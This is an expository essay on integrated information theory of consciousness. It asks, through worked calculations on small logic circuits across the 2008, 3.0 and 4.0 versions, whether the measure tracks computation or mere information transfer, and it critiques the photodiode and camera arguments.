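# Does integrated information measure computation or only the passing on of information?

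## What integrated information is and how it differs from transmitted information

Integrated information theory, or IIT, is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. Its central claim is that consciousness is integrated information, which is roughly the information that a physical system has as a whole and loses when it is cut into parts. The theory includes a formula for this quantity that in principle applies to anything whose parts affect one another, such as a brain or a few logic gates. But Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has computed it for a real physical system. The exact values in the literature come from small model networks.

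Two features of experience motivate integrated information theory (IIT). Each experience rules out an enormous number of others that a person might have had, and each comes as a whole. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) also points out that the cerebellum has more neurons than the thalamocortical system (the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to it), yet only the thalamocortical system is essential for consciousness. It adds that thalamocortical neurons are as active early in the night, when consciousness fades, as in quiet wakefulness. IIT looks at how the parts of a system constrain one another, since the amount of neural activity alone cannot be what matters.

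The word "information" can mislead because engineers use it for what a channel carries from a sender to a receiver. A wire that copies its input without error does this perfectly. A measure of integrated information might be high for such copying, or for combining several inputs into something that none of them contained. These would be very different things to identify with consciousness, and the difference appears even in circuits of two units.

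### Bits, gates and synergy

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy extends the idea to any probability distribution: H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two fair coins have 2 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is how much one variable's entropy falls, on average, when an observer learns the value of another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). It is the usual measure of transmitted information, and it does not depend on what a message means. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) stress in *Shannon information and integrated information* that Claude Shannon's theory, the source of these quantities, deals only with the probabilities of messages.

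Two binary units, A and B, are each on (1) or off (0) with equal probability, independently of each other. Their states determine the next state of a third unit, Y, through a fixed rule called a logic gate. Under COPY, Y takes on the state of A, whatever the state of B. Under AND, Y turns on only if A and B are both on. Under XOR ("exclusive or"), Y turns on if exactly one of them is on. Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs, so the unit turns on if an odd number of them are on.

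COPY transmits 1 bit, because Y is on half the time, giving it an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the state of A removes all of that uncertainty. XOR also transmits 1 bit, since Y is again on half the time and the states of A and B together determine it. The mutual information between inputs and output is therefore the same for both gates. The gates differ in how much information each input gives on its own. With COPY, A alone gives the full bit, but with XOR, A alone gives 0 bits about Y, and so does B. For example, if A is on, Y is still equally likely to be on or off, depending on B.

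Synergy is information that several sources give together but none gives alone. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, treat XOR as the standard example. They contrast synergy with unique information, which exactly one source carries, and redundant information, which a source shares with others. AND is a mixed case. Its output is on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Each input alone gives 0.311 bits, because the output must be off if an input is off, but is equally likely to be on or off if that input is on. Subtracting both single contributions from the total leaves 0.189 bits, which understates the synergy because the contributions overlap and the overlap is subtracted twice. Griffith and Koch therefore subtract the "union" of what the inputs give singly, which counts shared information once. Using a measure of this kind, Griffith (2026),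 in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, finds half a bit of synergy for AND. Other researchers go further and decompose the flow of information through a system over time into many more types. Parity is the extreme case, because an observer who knows nine of ten inputs still knows nothing about the output.

### The 2008 measure, step by step

Balduzzi and Tononi's version of integrated information is the easiest to calculate by hand. It applies to small networks that change state in discrete steps, where each unit's next state depends only on its present inputs. It concerns how far a system's current state narrows down the states it can have come from.

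The calculation starts by treating all 2ⁿ previous states of a system of n binary units as equally likely, including states the system would never reach on its own. Balduzzi and Tononi call this distribution the *a priori repertoire*. The analyst then puts the system into each of these states in turn, lets it run for one step, and notes which starting states lead to the present one. Bayes' rule, which is used to reason from an outcome back to its possible causes, turns the results into a second distribution, the *a posteriori repertoire*. Effective information is the reduction in uncertainty, calculated as n bits minus the entropy of the a posteriori repertoire.

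In a system of three AND gates, each with the other two as its inputs, effective information depends on the current state. If only the third gate is on, the first two must have been on and the third off. This is one of eight possible previous states, so effective information is 3 bits. If all three gates are off, four of the eight previous states could have led there, so effective information is 1 bit. Units that fire whatever happens, or that fire at random, generate no effective information.

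Up to this point, the measure is no different from transmitted information, and only the cut will separate them. Effective information, averaged over all present states and weighted by how often each arises, is exactly the mutual information between the system's past and its present when the past is set to the flat distribution.

To cut a system, the analyst divides its units into parts and repeats the procedure for each part, treating input from the other parts as random noise. Each part then has its own a posteriori repertoire, and the product of these, q, is the best reconstruction of the past from the parts taken separately. Integrated information is the relative entropy between the whole system's repertoire, p, and this product, Σ p log₂ (p/q). It is zero if the separate parts reconstruct the past as well as the whole does. Balduzzi and Tononi give the example of four units in two unconnected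 pairs, where the members of each pair copy each other. The four units generate 4 bits of effective information. A cut between the pairs loses none of it, so integrated information is 0.

That example also shows why the choice of cut matters. A cut through the middle of both pairs would have lost all 4 bits and made two unconnected systems look like one. The analyst therefore compares every possible division to find the one where the parts are most weakly connected, called the minimum partition. The losses must be corrected for size, because cutting off a single unit nearly always loses less information than splitting a system in half. Balduzzi and Tononi divide each loss by the product of the size, in bits, of the smallest part's a priori repertoire and the number of other parts. The minimum partition is the division with the lowest corrected loss, and the score is the uncorrected loss across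 it.

This example shows the whole procedure on two units, A and B. A copies B's previous state, and B is always off. A is now on and B is off.

The circuit has four possible previous states, each with probability 1/4. Since A is on, B must have been on, which leaves two states, one with A off and one with A on. Each now has probability 1/2, so effective information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. There is only one way to cut two units apart. The cut replaces A's single input with noise, so A's present state is equally compatible with either of its own previous states. B would be off in any case, so its state carries no information about its past either. The product of the two repertoires therefore assigns 1/4 to each of the four states. The relative entropy is ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. The circuit's integrated information is 1 bit because the cut removes all of its effective information.

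If A's rule is XOR instead, A turns on when exactly one of A and B was on. With A now on and B off, exactly one unit was on in the previous state, which again leaves two possibilities and 1 bit of effective information. After the cut, A combines its own previous state with noise, and the XOR of anything with a fair coin toss is a fair coin toss. The parts therefore specify nothing about the previous state, and the score is 1, the same as for the copying circuit.

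Griffith computed these values, averaged over states, for a set of two-unit circuits. The table shows the four circuits in which B is always off and A either keeps its own state or follows one of the gates above.

| Rule for A | Mutual information between past and present (bits) | Synergy (bits) | 2008 measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep own state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| COPY of B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
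| A XOR B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even in the 2008 version, integrated information differs from transmitted information because it excludes information that stays within a part. A unit that only holds its own state preserves a full bit but scores zero, because the bit never passes from one part to the other. Among circuits that do pass information between parts, however, copying scores as high as XOR and twice as high as AND.

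### What changed in IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) extended the theory to cover a state's effects as well as its causes. In this version, IIT 3.0, a state has to constrain both its possible causes and its possible effects, and only the smaller of the two amounts counts. Cuts also became one-way. The analyst puts noise on the connections from one part to the other, then tries the opposite direction, and keeps whichever cut does less damage. A unit that receives from a system but sends nothing back therefore adds nothing to it. Oizumi and colleagues compare such a unit to an employee who transcribes recordings of board meetings but cannot reply. The board affects the employee, but the employee is not part of the board. Every feedforward system, in which no unit's output ever returns to it, scores zero, and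 so do all four circuits in the table. IIT 3.0 also changed what the analyst compares before and after the cut. The analyst first tests whether each subset of units constrains the past and the future in a way that its own parts do not. If it does, the subset specifies a *concept*. In the paper's running example, a trio made of an OR, an AND and an XOR gate, six of the seven possible subsets specify concepts. The system's score, Φ, is the distance between the full set of concepts and what remains after the least damaging cut, which in the example leaves two of the six concepts intact. Where several overlapping sets of units have positive scores, only the set with the highest score counts. According to IIT, this set, called the *complex*, is what is conscious.

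*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) works with single states, whereas earlier versions of the theory compared whole distributions. A system's present state determines one cause state and one effect state, each chosen because it has the most *intrinsic information*. For a present state s and a possible effect s′, this is p(s′|s) × log₂ [p(s′|s) / p(s′)], where p(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over all present states. The logarithm measures how much s raises the probability of s′ above chance. The factor in front of it lowers the value when the system's power is spread over several outcomes. System integrated information, φs, compares the probability of the selected states in the intact system with their probability after a one-way cut at the minimum partition, and takes the smaller of the cause and effect values. In one three-unit network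 from the paper, a pair of units scores 0.17, all three together 0.13 and one unit alone 0.04, so the pair is the complex. A second calculation describes the complex from within. Each subset of units that irreducibly links a cause to an effect specifies a *distinction*, which replaces the "concept" of earlier versions. Where the causes or effects of several distinctions overlap on the same units in the same states, a *relation* binds them. The integrated information of all distinctions and relations adds up to structure integrated information, Φ. φs and Φ can behave quite differently, because φs depends on where the system is least integrated, while Φ grows with everything the system's subsets specify.

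Albantakis and colleagues measure these quantities in *ibits*, or intrinsic bits, to distinguish them from ordinary bits. The copying circuit above shows why. Its present state narrows four possible previous states to two, which gives 1 bit of effective information. But each of those two has a probability of only one half, so the intrinsic information on the cause side is half an ibit.

Integrated information can also exceed the amount of information a system could transmit. Griffith reports a cause-side φ of 6 for one state of a network of three binary units, whose total entropy cannot exceed 3 bits. Each unit turns on if at least one of the three was on, and φ is calculated for the state with all units off, which only an all-off past can produce. When noise replaces the links between units, each unit stays off only if both of its noisy inputs are off, which has a probability of 1/4. All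 three therefore stay off together with probability 1/64, and log₂ 64 is 6. Griffith takes such values as a sign that the formula doesn't measure what it was meant to. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) revises the formula to cap the score at the intrinsic information. The high values may be less of a problem than Griffith suggests, because IIT 4.0 measures how much a cut changes the probability of one particular state, and such a quantity need not stay within the capacity of a channel.

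### The identity claim and what a high score might mean

Oizumi and colleagues hold that an experience is identical with the conceptual structure of a complex. The arrangement of the concepts determines what the experience is like, and Φ determines how much of it there is. Albantakis and colleagues make the same claim about the structure of distinctions and relations. They call it an explanatory identity, meaning that the structure must account for every property of an experience, with no further ingredients. This is a much stronger claim than that some brain measure rises and falls with wakefulness. Barrett and colleagues separate "strong" IIT, which asserts the identity for every physical system, from "weak" IIT, which looks for quantities that help to explain consciousness in particular experiments. Evidence for weak IIT is not automatically evidence for strong IIT.

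Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, reject outright the idea that this identity makes consciousness a kind of computing. They hold that an experience is a structure that exists here and now, whereas a computation is something a system does, and that a computer could in principle do everything people do without experiencing anything. They also describe integrated information as "orthogonal" to Shannon's, since it concerns meaning and Shannon's concerns messages. But this view of what consciousness is leaves open which circuits score high on integrated information. Even if experience is a structure, high scores could occur only in circuits whose units combine their inputs, or equally in circuits that only pass states around. One can check this by calculating the score for each circuit.

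Integrated information might measure any of three things. The least demanding is transfer, which happens when the state of one part can be read from the later state of another. A single wire is enough for this. The 2008 measure matches transfer in the small circuits above, where a bit copied to another part gets the maximum score and a bit kept in the same part scores zero. The IIT 3.0 and 4.0 measures do not match it, because both give a wire with no return path a score of zero.

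Two-way dependence between parts is a stricter condition, because each part must affect the other and be affected by it, so the wiring has to form a loop. But no unit has to combine inputs, and two units that only swap states fully meet the condition. The one-way cuts of IIT 3.0 and 4.0 test for this kind of dependence almost by definition.

The most demanding candidate is joint computation, where a unit's next state depends on several inputs taken together, as in AND, XOR or parity. Synergy is its natural measure. Joint computation is not enough for a high score in the later versions, where the XOR circuit without a return path scores zero despite having one bit of synergy. It might still be necessary, or it might raise the score of a circuit that already has a loop.

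According to Griffith, the last two candidates differ in what they require a system to be irreducible to. If it must be irreducible to separate parts, then two units that swap states are as irreducible as a pair can be, since each unit's state comes entirely from the other. If it must be irreducible to separate streams of information, the same pair is wholly reducible, because one stream runs from the first unit to the second, another runs back, and the two never combine. Griffith prefers the second requirement and would rebuild the measure on synergy, but accepts that the first is coherent. The choice matters more for IIT than for a general measure of complexity because, under IIT's claim that consciousness is identical to integrated information, it determines what a system needs to be conscious.

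## The 2009 contrast between copying detectors and concept-forming detectors

On the 2008 measure, a two-unit circuit that copies a bit scores as high as one that computes XOR. In *Qualia*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) apply this measure, which they had published a year earlier, to two other small circuits, and there it seems to distinguish computing from copying. The circuit that copies its inputs has no integrated information, while the one that combines its inputs into what they call concepts has 4 bits.

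Both circuits consist of a layer of sensors and a layer of detectors. Each sensor is on or off and takes its state from outside the circuit. Each detector applies a fixed rule to the states of one or more sensors. A detector's state has no effect on later states of the sensors or detectors, so effective information here measures only how far the detectors' present states narrow down the pattern that the sensors showed one step before.

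### One detector

Four sensors can show 2⁴ = 16 patterns, which the measure treats as equally likely. If a detector's current state is compatible with k of these patterns, its effective information is log₂(16/k) bits.

A COPY detector copies the state of one sensor and ignores the other three. If it is on, that sensor was on, which leaves 8 of the 16 possible patterns. If it is off, the other 8 remain. Either way, the information is log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.

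A BAR detector receives input from all four sensors and fires only for 1100, 0110 and 0011, where two neighbouring sensors are on and the other two are off. When it fires, 3 input patterns are possible, so its effective information is log₂(16/3) = 2.415 bits. When it does not fire, 13 patterns are possible, so its effective information is log₂(16/13) = 0.300 bits. It fires for only 3 of the 16 patterns, so the average is (3/16 × 2.415) + (13/16 × 0.300), or about 0.7 bits. The BAR detector therefore generates much more effective information than COPY when it fires, but less on average.

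When all patterns are equally likely, no rule can average more information than COPY, because a detector with two states carries at most 1 bit. Balduzzi and Tononi accept this but argue that real inputs have structure. Neurons receive thousands of inputs and send a single output, so they have to discard nearly everything, and a neuron that responds to a common combination can get more information from its input than one that copies a single line. The example gives a rough estimate of how much structure this takes. If bars make up a share b of the inputs, the BAR detector averages 2.415b + 0.300(1 − b) bits, which exceeds 1 bit once b is above about one third, compared with 3/16 (19%) when all patterns are equally likely.

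If half of all inputs are bars, the formula gives an average of 1.36 bits, but a two-state unit can transmit at most 1 bit, so this gain is not in transmitted information. The average exceeds 1 bit because the measure compares each detector state with 16 equally likely patterns, but weights the states by how often they occur with structured input, where the patterns are not equally likely. The claim that combining extracts more information from structured input is therefore true of little besides effective information averaged in this mixed way.

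Effective information also does not distinguish copying from combining in the simplest case. A PARITY detector signals whether the number of sensors that are on is even or odd. Eight patterns are even and eight are odd, so it always generates 1 bit. COPY also always generates 1 bit, although it depends on only one sensor and PARITY depends on all four. Balduzzi and Tononi need another quantity to express this difference.

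### Tangled connections and the 2009 definition of a concept

That quantity is *entanglement*, written γ. It measures the difference between what a set of connections specifies about the past together and what the same connections specify separately. To find what one connection specifies by itself, the analyst replaces the others with noise.

Consider an AND gate with two inputs that is currently off. Taken alone, the connection from the first input makes it twice as likely that this input was off as that it was on (2/3 against 1/3). This provides only 0.08 bits of information, which Balduzzi and Tononi paraphrase as "probably not" the first input. The second connection gives the same result for the second input. Multiplying the two results assigns 4/9 to both inputs having been off, 2/9 to each case with one input on, and 1/9 to both having been on. But the intact gate excludes the last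 case, since both inputs on would have turned it on, and assigns 1/3 to each of the other three. This amounts to "not both", which is not equivalent to any product of two "probably nots". The relative entropy between the two distributions, γ, is 0.25 bits, and because it is above zero the connections are called *tangled*.

The paper then replaces the AND gate with two "noisy copy" units, each of which never fires if its input was off and fires half the time if its input was on. When a unit is silent, its input was off with probability 2/3 and on with probability 1/3. This gives 0.08 bits, the same as for each input to the AND gate. Together, two silent units with separate inputs specify the product distribution above, including the 1/9 probability that both inputs were on, so γ is zero. The individual connections specify the same information in both circuits, which differ only in what the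 connections specify together.

A connection's contribution also depends on which others are already in place. Each input to the silent AND gate gives 0.08 bits alone and 0.33 bits when added to the other. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore say that a connection works in a *context*. They define a concept as the difference that a set of connections makes in some context, provided that this difference does not break down into a product of simpler ones, so that γ is above zero. In IIT 3.0, by contrast, a concept belongs to a set of units and needs effects as well as causes.

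Single connections also count as concepts because they cannot be divided. A COPY detector therefore has a concept, which the paper calls the simplest possible one: that things are one way rather than another. Both circuits have concepts, and the contrast is between elementary concepts and concepts that span several connections.

For the BAR detector, the paper gives γ, the entanglement, as 0.25 bits. When the detector fires, its four connections generate 2.4 bits together and 0.08 bits each on their own, a surplus of about 2.1 bits. γ is much smaller than this surplus because entanglement, like integrated information, is the loss across the weakest division. Here that division puts the first and third sensors in one group and the second and fourth in the other. All three bar patterns have exactly one sensor on in each group, and each group's connections capture this without the other group.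 They miss only that the first and fourth sensors cannot be on together. The product of the two groups therefore gives the pattern 1001 a probability of 1/9, just as the two halves of the AND gate gave 1/9 to both inputs being on, and the loss is the same quarter of a bit. In a PARITY detector, by contrast, any group of connections that leaves out even one sensor specifies nothing, so γ is the full 1 bit.

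### Two detectors

In the main contrast, each circuit has two detectors. In the copying circuit, each detector copies its own sensor. Two sensors can show four patterns, and the detectors' states rule out all but one, so effective information is always 2 bits. Cutting the circuit between the two sensor–detector couples loses none of this information, so the circuit's integrated information is 0. Each couple on its own has 1 bit.

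In the other circuit, a MINORITY detector and a PARITY detector receive input from the same four sensors. MINORITY fires if fewer than two sensors are on. Balduzzi and Tononi consider the moment after all four sensors were silent. MINORITY is then firing, which is compatible with five of the 16 sensor patterns (no sensor on, or any one of the four), so it generates log₂(16/5) = 1.7 bits. PARITY indicates that an even number of sensors were on, which is compatible with eight patterns, so it generates 1 bit. The detectors generate 2.7 bits separately but log₂ 16 = 4 bits together, because zero is the only even number below two and so only one of the 16 patterns is compatible with both outputs.

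The paper gives γ for this circuit as 1.5 bits. Dividing the sensors into two pairs reproduces this figure. With noise on the other connections, each pair's connections give a probability of 0.6 that both of its sensors were silent. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.36 that all four were silent. In the intact circuit that probability is 1, so the difference is log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. Integrated information is the full 4 bits because, after a correction for size, the division that loses the least information severs every connection and removes everything the detectors specify.

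The pattern in which all sensors are silent is one of 16, and it is the most favourable. The two detectors have four joint outcomes, and the same counting gives the effective information for each. The last column shows the result of applying the 2008 procedure to the whole circuit of six units.

| Sensors on | Number of patterns | MINORITY | PARITY | Effective information, separately added (bits) | Effective information, together (bits) | Integrated information (bits) |
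|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | on | even | 2.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | on | odd | 2.7 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2 or 4 | 7 | off | even | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | off | odd | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average over the 16 patterns | | | | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Balduzzi and Tononi report the average of 1.8 bits and note that it is less than the 2 bits from two COPY detectors. As with BAR, they expect the combining circuit to exceed the COPY detectors only when the right patterns are common.

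The claim that the detectors generate more information together than apart holds for only 5 of the 16 patterns, those with no sensor on or three on. In the other 11, the joint figure is lower than the sum. No pair of noise-free detectors can generate more together than apart on average, because the joint entropy of two outputs never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies. The example does show synergy between the sensors, whose connections specify more together than apart, but the two detectors overlap slightly on average.

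Integrated information drops even more steeply outside the favourable state. With one sensor on, MINORITY alone narrows the possibilities to five patterns, and PARITY removes only one of them, so cutting off PARITY loses log₂(5/4) = 0.3 bits. With two or four sensors on, PARITY alone leaves eight patterns, and MINORITY removes only the one with every sensor off, so cutting off MINORITY loses log₂(8/7) = 0.2 bits. In these 11 patterns, the whole circuit generates less integrated information than the four sensors do with just one detector (1.7 bits with MINORITY when one sensor is on, 1 bit with PARITY when two or four are on). The whole circuit averages 0.9 bits, slightly below the 1 bit that a single sensor and its COPY detector generate in every state.

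Balduzzi and Tononi draw a stronger conclusion from the silent pattern. They write that "no single entity" in the copying circuit knows the state of both sensors. The circuit contains two systems that know one bit each. The combining circuit is a complex that knows its whole input at once, in this case that every sensor is silent. The paper puts "knows" in quotation marks for the copying circuit, but the word has a definite meaning under the measure, where a system has information as a single entity if every cut would lose some of it.

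Nothing in the combining circuit knows, in the ordinary sense of the word, that all the sensors are silent, though. The MINORITY detector's state is compatible with five patterns and the PARITY detector's with eight. Neither detector receives the other's state, and no further unit receives both. Only an observer who looks at both detectors can conclude that only one pattern is left, and that observer could equally well combine the two bits in the copying circuit. The circuits differ in that each bit in the copying circuit depends on one sensor, whereas MINORITY and PARITY each depend on all four. This is a good reason to say that the sensors do not contribute separately in the combining circuit, but it isn't evidence that the circuit combines the two detectors' results.

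### What differs besides the rule

The comparison of 0 bits with 4 doesn't isolate the effect of computing with information rather than passing it on, because the circuits also differ in other ways. The copying circuit has two sensors and two connections, while the other has four sensors and eight connections. With only two sensors, the copying circuit could not have reached 4 bits under any rule. Its two halves also share no sensor, whereas MINORITY and PARITY share all of theirs. Changing these features one at a time shows which of them produce the zero.

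Two PARITY detectors that share no sensors, each computing the XOR of its own two, together generate 2 bits. A cut between the halves loses nothing, so integrated information is 0, as it is with two COPY detectors. Integrated information in the 2009 example is therefore 0 because the two halves are separate, and it would be 0 whatever the detectors computed.

A circuit can still score 0 even if its detectors combine overlapping inputs. If two PARITY detectors receive input from the same four sensors, their states always agree, so cutting one off loses nothing and the score is 0. Balduzzi and Tononi give a similar example of redundancy, about learning. Two detectors receive input from all four sensors, and each fires if more than one sensor is on. The patterns 1010, 0011 and 1011 stand for red wine, white wine and rosé. All three make both detectors fire, so the circuit specifies only "wine".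 After learning removes three of the connections, the two detectors depend on different sensors, and the three wines give three different results. The combining circuit scores above zero only if its detectors specify different things about overlapping inputs, as MINORITY and PARITY do.

Finally, a circuit can have integrated information even if no unit has more than one input to combine. If one detector copies a sensor and a second detector copies the first, the three units form a chain, and every cut through the chain breaks at least one link and loses at least 1 bit. The chain's two connections are not tangled, since each specifies the past of a different unit. Balduzzi and Tononi state that units joined by tangled connections are guaranteed to belong to a complex, but they do not claim the reverse, and their own examples rule it out. In one example, a feedforward grid, each layer forms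 its own tangled group and γ is zero between the layers, but the grid as a whole is a complex.

The example does support the narrower claim that, in a circuit with one layer of sensors and two detectors, the whole can score above zero only if at least one detector combines inputs. Suppose neither detector depends on more than one sensor. If they depend on different sensors, the circuit splits into two parts, and if they depend on the same sensor, the second detector is redundant. Inputs can meet only inside a detector in this circuit, so integration and joint computation go together. In a chain or a loop, information can link the parts of a system without any unit combining inputs, so integration can occur without joint computation.

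Another pair of circuits in the same paper is better matched. Both have four units and generate 4 bits of effective information. One consists of the two separate copying pairs and has no integrated information. In the other, nine connections join the units, and each unit fires if it receives at least two spikes. This circuit has 2 bits of integrated information when only the first unit is on. Size and effective information therefore can't explain the difference, but wiring and rule are still confounded, since only the second circuit is connected throughout. A cleaner test, possible with circuits of two units, would hold the relayed bits fixed and change only the rule.

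### The same circuits under IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0

Neither detector circuit has a path from the detectors back to the sensors. This did not rule out a high score in 2008, when Balduzzi and Tononi wrote that feedforward architectures can generate high integrated information, though inefficiently. They also reported low values for systems that merely copy or replay states, so the 2009 contrast fits the theory at the time.

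IIT 3.0 removed the combining circuit's advantage. Oizumi and colleagues argue that a purely feedforward system can never form a complex, whatever logic functions its units perform. Nothing inside the system affects the input layer, and the output layer affects nothing inside it, so neither can be part of a complex. The same argument then excludes the next layers in, until nothing remains. A system with only a layer of sensors and a layer of detectors is eliminated in one step, so the two COPY detectors score zero, and so do MINORITY and PARITY.

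Under the later definition, the circuit that Balduzzi and Tononi labelled "conceptual" loses its concepts as well as its system score, because a concept now needs both causes and effects in the system. A detector constrains its causes but has no effects if its output goes nowhere in the system, and a sensor has effects but no causes there.

Oizumi and colleagues use almost the same pair of detectors to explain the new rule. One gate turns on if an even number of its inputs are on, and the other turns on if most of them are. When both gates are on, all the inputs must have been on, the opposite of the silent pattern from 2009. The two gates also count as a joint mechanism if an AND gate receives both their outputs, because the fact that all inputs were on then makes a difference to the system that neither gate makes alone. If the outputs go to separate places, that fact makes no difference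 to anything that follows, and the pair reduces to its two members. The pair also fails to count if the gates have separate inputs, because they then lack a joint cause, even if a shared AND gate receives their outputs. The 2009 circuit has the shared inputs but lacks a unit that receives both results, which is also why it was doubtful whether anything in the circuit detected that all the sensors were silent.

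IIT 4.0 reaches the zero more directly. One of the one-way cuts that the analyst must try replaces any input from the detectors to the sensors with noise. There is no such input, so the cut changes no probabilities and φs is 0. Albantakis and colleagues give the general condition that φs is zero unless the system is *strongly connected*, meaning that a path of connections leads from every unit to every other. In their paper, a ring of six units that only copy their neighbours, with some noise, has a φs of 1.74 ibits, so copying can even rank above combining.

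Only the example's account of causes still holds. MINORITY and PARITY together specify something about the sensors that neither specifies alone, and in IIT 3.0 this is still half of what a joint concept requires. The other half would require a unit that receives both detectors' outputs, and to form a complex the circuit would also need a path from that unit back to the sensors. The copying circuit's score of zero is more robust, but for a reason that has little to do with copying. If each COPY detector sent its state back to its own sensor, the circuit would become two copying pairs. Each pair would have a positive score under the later versions, but the whole circuit would still score zero because nothing connects the pairs.

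## The photodiode and the camera as arguments about experience

The circuit with two COPY detectors is a small version of a digital camera, an example used to argue for IIT's claim that consciousness is integrated information. The theory's two starting points, the variety and the unity of experience, go back to Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004). In their 2008 paper, Balduzzi and Tononi present a thought experiment for each, using a photodiode for variety and a camera for unity.

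In the photodiode thought experiment, a person watches a screen turn on and off and says "light" or "dark". A photodiode, a simple light sensor, faces the same screen and beeps when the screen is on. Both tell the two cases apart, but presumably only the person sees anything. Balduzzi and Tononi explain the difference by the number of alternative states each one rules out. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering one yields 1 bit. The person would enter a different state for every frame of every film ever made, and seeing plain darkness rules out all of these states. On this account, seeing a dark screen is as informative for the person as seeing a busy street, because only the number of alternatives counts.

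The camera example addresses the worry that any device with enough states would be conscious. An idealized sensor chip with a million binary photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or a million bits, and it too enters a different state for every frame. Yet "few would argue that the camera is conscious". Its photodiodes do not interact, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change the camera's performance. By contrast, when surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, the patient experiences the right half of the visual field independently of the left.

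The argument can be written out as follows:

1. A person who sees a dark screen has an experience, and a photodiode that registers it does not.
2. The difference is that the person's state rules out vastly more alternatives.
3. So a conscious system needs a large repertoire of states (from 1 and 2).
4. A camera chip has a large repertoire but is not conscious.
5. So a large repertoire is not enough (from 4).
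6. What the chip lacks is integration, since its repertoire belongs to a million separate parts.
7. So a conscious system needs a large repertoire that it has as a whole (from 3 and 6).
8. Consciousness is integrated information.

Premises 1 and 4 are intuitions, and 2 and 6 are proposed explanations of them. The last step is the weak one because it moves from two requirements for consciousness (7) to a claim about what consciousness is (8).

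### The camera as a large copying circuit

If each photodiode consists of a sensor and a detector that copies it, the chip is the 2009 copying circuit with a million couples instead of two. The chip has a million bits of effective information, but cutting between the couples again loses none of it, so its integrated information is zero.

As in the small circuit, the chip scores 0 because its parts are separate, not because they copy. A million people in sealed rooms would also score 0 as a group. A zero for the whole therefore doesn't settle whether the parts are conscious, and according to IIT they are, slightly. In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) quotes Tononi's 2008 claim that a binary photodiode "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". On that view, the chip is a million minimal consciousnesses, premise 4 is true only of the chip as a whole, and premise 1 is false as stated. Tononi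 can restate premise 1 as a difference of degree, and a theory may correct the intuitions that led to it, but those intuitions then can't also count as evidence for the theory.

The thought experiment also doesn't match the formula. The photodiode's 1 bit is information about the screen, which is outside it. The 2008 measure treats input from outside a system as noise, so a photodiode modelled as a single unit driven by light generates no effective information. It generates 1 bit only if the sensor counts as part of the system. From IIT 3.0 on, the detector must also affect the sensor, so the photodiode in the original story, which only drives a beeper, would score zero. The minimal conscious photodiode in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* therefore has two elements that communicate with each other.

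### What the examples leave open

A person and a photodiode differ in how many alternatives each can distinguish, but also in memory, attention and having a body. Cerullo finds no argument beyond Tononi's own intuition for treating the number of alternatives as the difference that matters for consciousness. Brains must discriminate among many states to represent the world, but it doesn't follow that consciousness consists in discriminating among them. Bayne (2018) adds a counterexample to the strongest form of premise 2 in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*. People with achromatopsia have lost the capacity to experience colour but can still see that a screen is light, so seeing light does not require the capacity to rule out red.

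Premise 6 is better supported. If nothing in one part of a system depends on any other part, it is hard to see what would make the states of those parts one experience. That is a good reason to think integration is necessary for a unified experience, but it rests on the unity of experience rather than on the camera. The camera is only one device that lacks both integration and consciousness, so it proves little about other systems. It also can't show that integration is sufficient. For that, every system with high integrated information would have to have experience, and the camera has no integrated information. Cerullo likewise concludes that integration is at most necessary. Critics think it is not sufficient, because large grids of simple gates can have high integrated information without, in their view, having experience. Tononi accepts that such grids are conscious.

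The camera example also gives no reason to prefer one formula over another. Its photodiodes don't pass their states to one another, depend on one another or combine inputs, so measures of transfer between parts, two-way dependence and joint computation would all give zero.

Telling them apart takes extra wiring. Suppose each pixel passes its state to the next one in a line, roughly as charge-coupled devices do when they read out an image. Cutting the line would now ruin the picture, so this chip passes the test that the original failed, and its 2008 score is positive. Under the later versions, it still scores zero unless the last pixel also passes its state back to the first. The resulting ring has a positive score under every version, although no pixel combines anything. A defender of IIT could fairly reply that the amount is tiny, since cutting a ring of a million pixels into two halves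 breaks only two links, and the 2008 measure therefore gives it 2 bits of integrated information out of a million bits of effective information. But the defender would still be accepting that relaying states is enough for some integrated information and so, if step 8 is right, for some consciousness.

### A rival theory that fits the same examples

Cerullo tests the argument by inventing a deliberately trivial competitor, Circular Coordinated Message Theory. Its founding principle is that consciousness is related to information travelling in feedback loops. He declares this principle self-evident, in imitation of IIT. The amount of consciousness is called Omicron, and it equals the circulation of information in the whole system minus the circulation in a minimal partition of it. He gives no formula for circulation.

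The photodiode has no circular pathway, so it is not conscious. In a person looking at a dark room, signals travel round many loops between cortex and thalamus, so Omicron is high. Splitting the brain leaves many loops in each hemisphere, so it produces two conscious systems. The cerebellum has a modular design with few lateral connections, so few signals circulate there. Tononi cites these cases in favour of IIT, and Cerullo concludes that they support both theories equally. The camera also fits, since its photodiodes form no loops.

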